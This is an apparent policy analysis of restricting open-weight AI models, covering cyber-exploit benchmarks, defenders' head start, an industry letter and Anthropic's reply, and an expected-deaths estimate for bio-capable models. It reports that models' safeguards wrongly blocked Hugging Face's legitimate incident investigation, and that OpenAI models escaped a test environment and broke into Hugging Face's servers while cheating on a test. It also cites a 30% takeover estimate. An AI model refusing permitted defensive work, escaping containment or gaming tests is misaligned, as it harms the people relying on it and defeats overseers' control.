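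Other results involve similar help. In the CyberGym test, the model is given a description of each flaw along with the source code and has to reproduce the flaw, according to the software blog jyn.dev. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% therefore doesn't show that it can find five out of six flaws on its own.

Such help makes a test unrealistic if an attacker would not have it. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. A fix shows roughly where the flaw is, much as AISLE's selection did, and any attacker could read these fixes.

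The restriction gave a head start of only months, and by August it had clearly lost much of its effect. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security executive Alex Stamos predicted that open-weight models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced nearly as many complete attacks as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is further behind, with a lag of 6 to 7 months, which would place it level with the hosted models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

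### What defenders can do with a few months

Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to help fix security bugs in Firefox. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, it fixed 423 in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better techniques for using the models as well as better models, so not all of the increase came from Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

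Firefox is a favourable case, though, because Mozilla controls the code, has a dedicated security team and can update most users automatically. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 97 (6%).

Installing a software fix often takes longer than writing it. jyn.dev argues that installation is the hard part because critical systems may need someone to visit them or a careful series of updates that avoids an outage. A repaired version of Linux does not help a power company that still runs an old version of Windows. The blog recommends that governments pay for installation and set deadlines for it. It also predicts an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra within about a year.

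Until users install a fix, attackers can use it to learn about the flaw it repairs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. It did the same for eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, although it could not see the source code. Publishing hundreds of fixes can therefore help attackers too, so a head start is most valuable to organisations that can distribute fixes quickly.

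Money and access also help defenders. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and it gave access to over 40 organisations beyond its founding partners. It also acknowledged that defending the world's software might take years, while AI abilities would probably advance substantially in months. Limits on access are also hard to enforce. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors without permission.

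A delay of a few months would help much less in biology. Amodei points out that defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed and distributed COVID-19 vaccines. A government could use the delay to require DNA suppliers to screen orders, which would make an attack harder, but it could not vaccinate a population against an unknown virus.

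### Lost defence, research and independence

Restriction can also take tools away from defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers while trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but CBS News reports that the safeguards on advanced hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies one of them as GLM-5.2.

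Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concludes from this that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, considers the claim overstated. He told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

The incident is strong evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders during an emergency. It is weaker evidence against withholding weights, because the developers could have given Hugging Face vetted access in advance. GLM-5.2 also trailed the best hosted models by several months, so a rule that restricted only the most dangerous new models might still have left it available to Hugging Face. But nobody can vet every hospital and school before an attack, and all of them can use an open-weight model without vetting.

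*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while small local models could cheaply check messages for fraud and review logs. Instead of restrictions on weights, it proposes that companies selling access to models police their own services. That would help against people who copy a hosted model through fraudulent accounts, but not against an attacker who has already downloaded a model and runs it privately.

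Restricting weights would also hinder safety research that requires access to them, such as studying what happens inside a model as it answers. AISI says that one of its teams depends on this access. It is less clear how much research needs the largest open-weight models. One critic found that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's full-size R1 and V3 and mostly worked with much smaller models. If that is typical, a developer could withhold its largest model and still preserve most of the research benefit by publishing the small ones.

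The concern about power is harder to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people in a future with open weights to free farmers who own their land, and people in a future without them to serfs, because they would depend on a company's permission. Someone who runs a model at home keeps it even if a company changes its rules.

For many countries, the company would also be foreign. Gomes cites a survey of cloud services in which only 39 countries hosted any public cloud region, and 30 of those offered AI chips. The United States has about three quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputing performance, and China has about 15%. A country with little computing power can adapt a small open-weight model on ordinary servers but can't train a comparable one.

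Gomes adds that restrictions may push people towards suppliers that nobody oversees. His evidence, which is mostly indirect, includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These cases show that people evade rules on chips and software, but not how much misuse would remain if the most dangerous weights had never been public. Evading a ban on using a file is much easier than obtaining a file that its developer kept secure.

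### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies made these benefits the core of an open letter published on 24 July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that 25 companies had signed when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it. Three days later it had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) puts the number at more than 270 on 3 August. The signatories include OpenAI, Google and Meta.

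The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper to adopt, increase competition, and let customers avoid dependence on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a larger community of researchers will find and repair more weaknesses. They add that relying on a few hosted models would create single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

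Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, writing that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. He thinks forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping companies from copying American models on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

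Amodei disagrees with the letter about defence. He doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials.

Neither side wants to ban open-weight models as a category, and both accept that published weights are harder to control. They disagree about when evidence is needed. A protection that depends on demonstrated harm comes too late for a nearly complete capability, whereas testing before release is early enough, provided the testers fine-tune the model. Amodei's post leaves open what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the tests.

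Astral Codex Ten similarly notes that Anthropic supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, while many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products that benefit from free models.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

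Few people on either side have put a number on the harm. One exception is an analysis from mid-2025, written soon after Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4. It estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that open-weight models that could significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation.

Nearly all of this expected harm comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks such open-weight models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. For the figure to reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19.

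The estimate compares a world with such open-weight models to one where nobody publishes them and hosted models have good safeguards. It also assumes that at least a few moderately competent people would try to cause a pandemic. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, the author puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large.

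He nevertheless thinks open weights at this level probably do more good than harm, because he worries more about AI systems that escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over all possibilities. Open weights could reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the companies fine-tune and examine capable models freely, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

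With a world population of 8 billion, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open weights would offset the 100,000 deaths it causes if it reduced that total by just one part in 16,000. This explains how the author can accept so many deaths, but it is also the weakest part of his argument, because nobody can measure such a small effect or even tell whether it is positive. Open weights also help people outside the leading companies make AI more capable, which the author considers probably harmful. If the net effect were to increase the danger by one part in 16,000, publishing would add 100,000 expected deaths to the original 100,000.

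The author doesn't advocate releasing such models, and he calls a company's decision to do so "unilateral and aggressive". He only thinks that people worried mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against their release. He also wants developers to filter virology out of training data and support screening of DNA orders.

### Waiting for a warning

Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar position for political reasons. It is neutral on open weights and expects them to become unsustainable eventually, but it argues that a campaign for a ban would fail and use up goodwill. Governments tend to ignore a coming disaster and react strongly to the first small one. It argues that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack with few deaths would probably lead to a ban before AI enables much deadlier ones. It notes that the median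 number of deaths in a list of past bioterrorist incidents is zero.

However, the median is weak evidence about the estimate of 100,000. If the yearly chance of a pandemic rose by 0.33 percentage points, about 299 years out of 300 would pass without an additional pandemic. The author accepts the related objection that attacks are so rare that none may happen while AI is only slightly helpful to attackers.

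A ban after the first attack would also leave people with the weights they already had. If further training could make those models much more dangerous, the harm could keep growing after the ban. Waiting is a better policy for hosted models, or for open-weight models that would be expensive to train further.

### What would reverse the balance

For a nearly complete capability, the estimate of deaths must also be multiplied by the chance that somebody finishes the capability and publishes the result. If that chance is 20%, the expected number of deaths falls from 100,000 a year to 20,000. The table shows how other changes to the assumptions would affect the decision.

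| Changed assumption | Effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer publishes an equally dangerous model three months later | Withholding prevents about 25,000 deaths in total | Release |
| Such models raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by only 0.01% | About 3,000 expected deaths a year | Release |
| Attackers can easily get the same help from hosted models | Many of the deaths would happen anyway | Release |
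| AI is expected to kill 0.1% of humanity instead of 20% | Open weights must reduce that danger by 1.25%, not 0.006%, to break even | Restriction |
| Companies give outside researchers good access to hosted models | Open weights add much less to safety research | Restriction |
| The model can help experts design new pathogens | Worse pandemics become possible | Restriction |

The estimate's author would change his mind in the last case. He would also oppose open weights for models that could speed up AI research by about half, or that could copy themselves and survive without human help.

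Even a short delay looks worthwhile by these figures if the danger is biological. Preventing 25,000 deaths in three months would be worth $25 billion at the lower value per life, far more than most developers could earn from publishing a model three months sooner. This holds only if the model has the ability or someone could cheaply add it. If the chance of that were only 1%, the delay would prevent 250 expected deaths, worth $250 million, and the value of the lost defensive and commercial use of a popular model could easily be larger.

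In cybersecurity, whether a restriction is worthwhile depends more on how defenders use the delay. A five-month delay prevents many attacks if the fixes are installed by the end of it, but mainly postpones them if most flaws are still unrepaired. Once the fixes are installed, a longer delay may do little except inconvenience people who would have used the model well.
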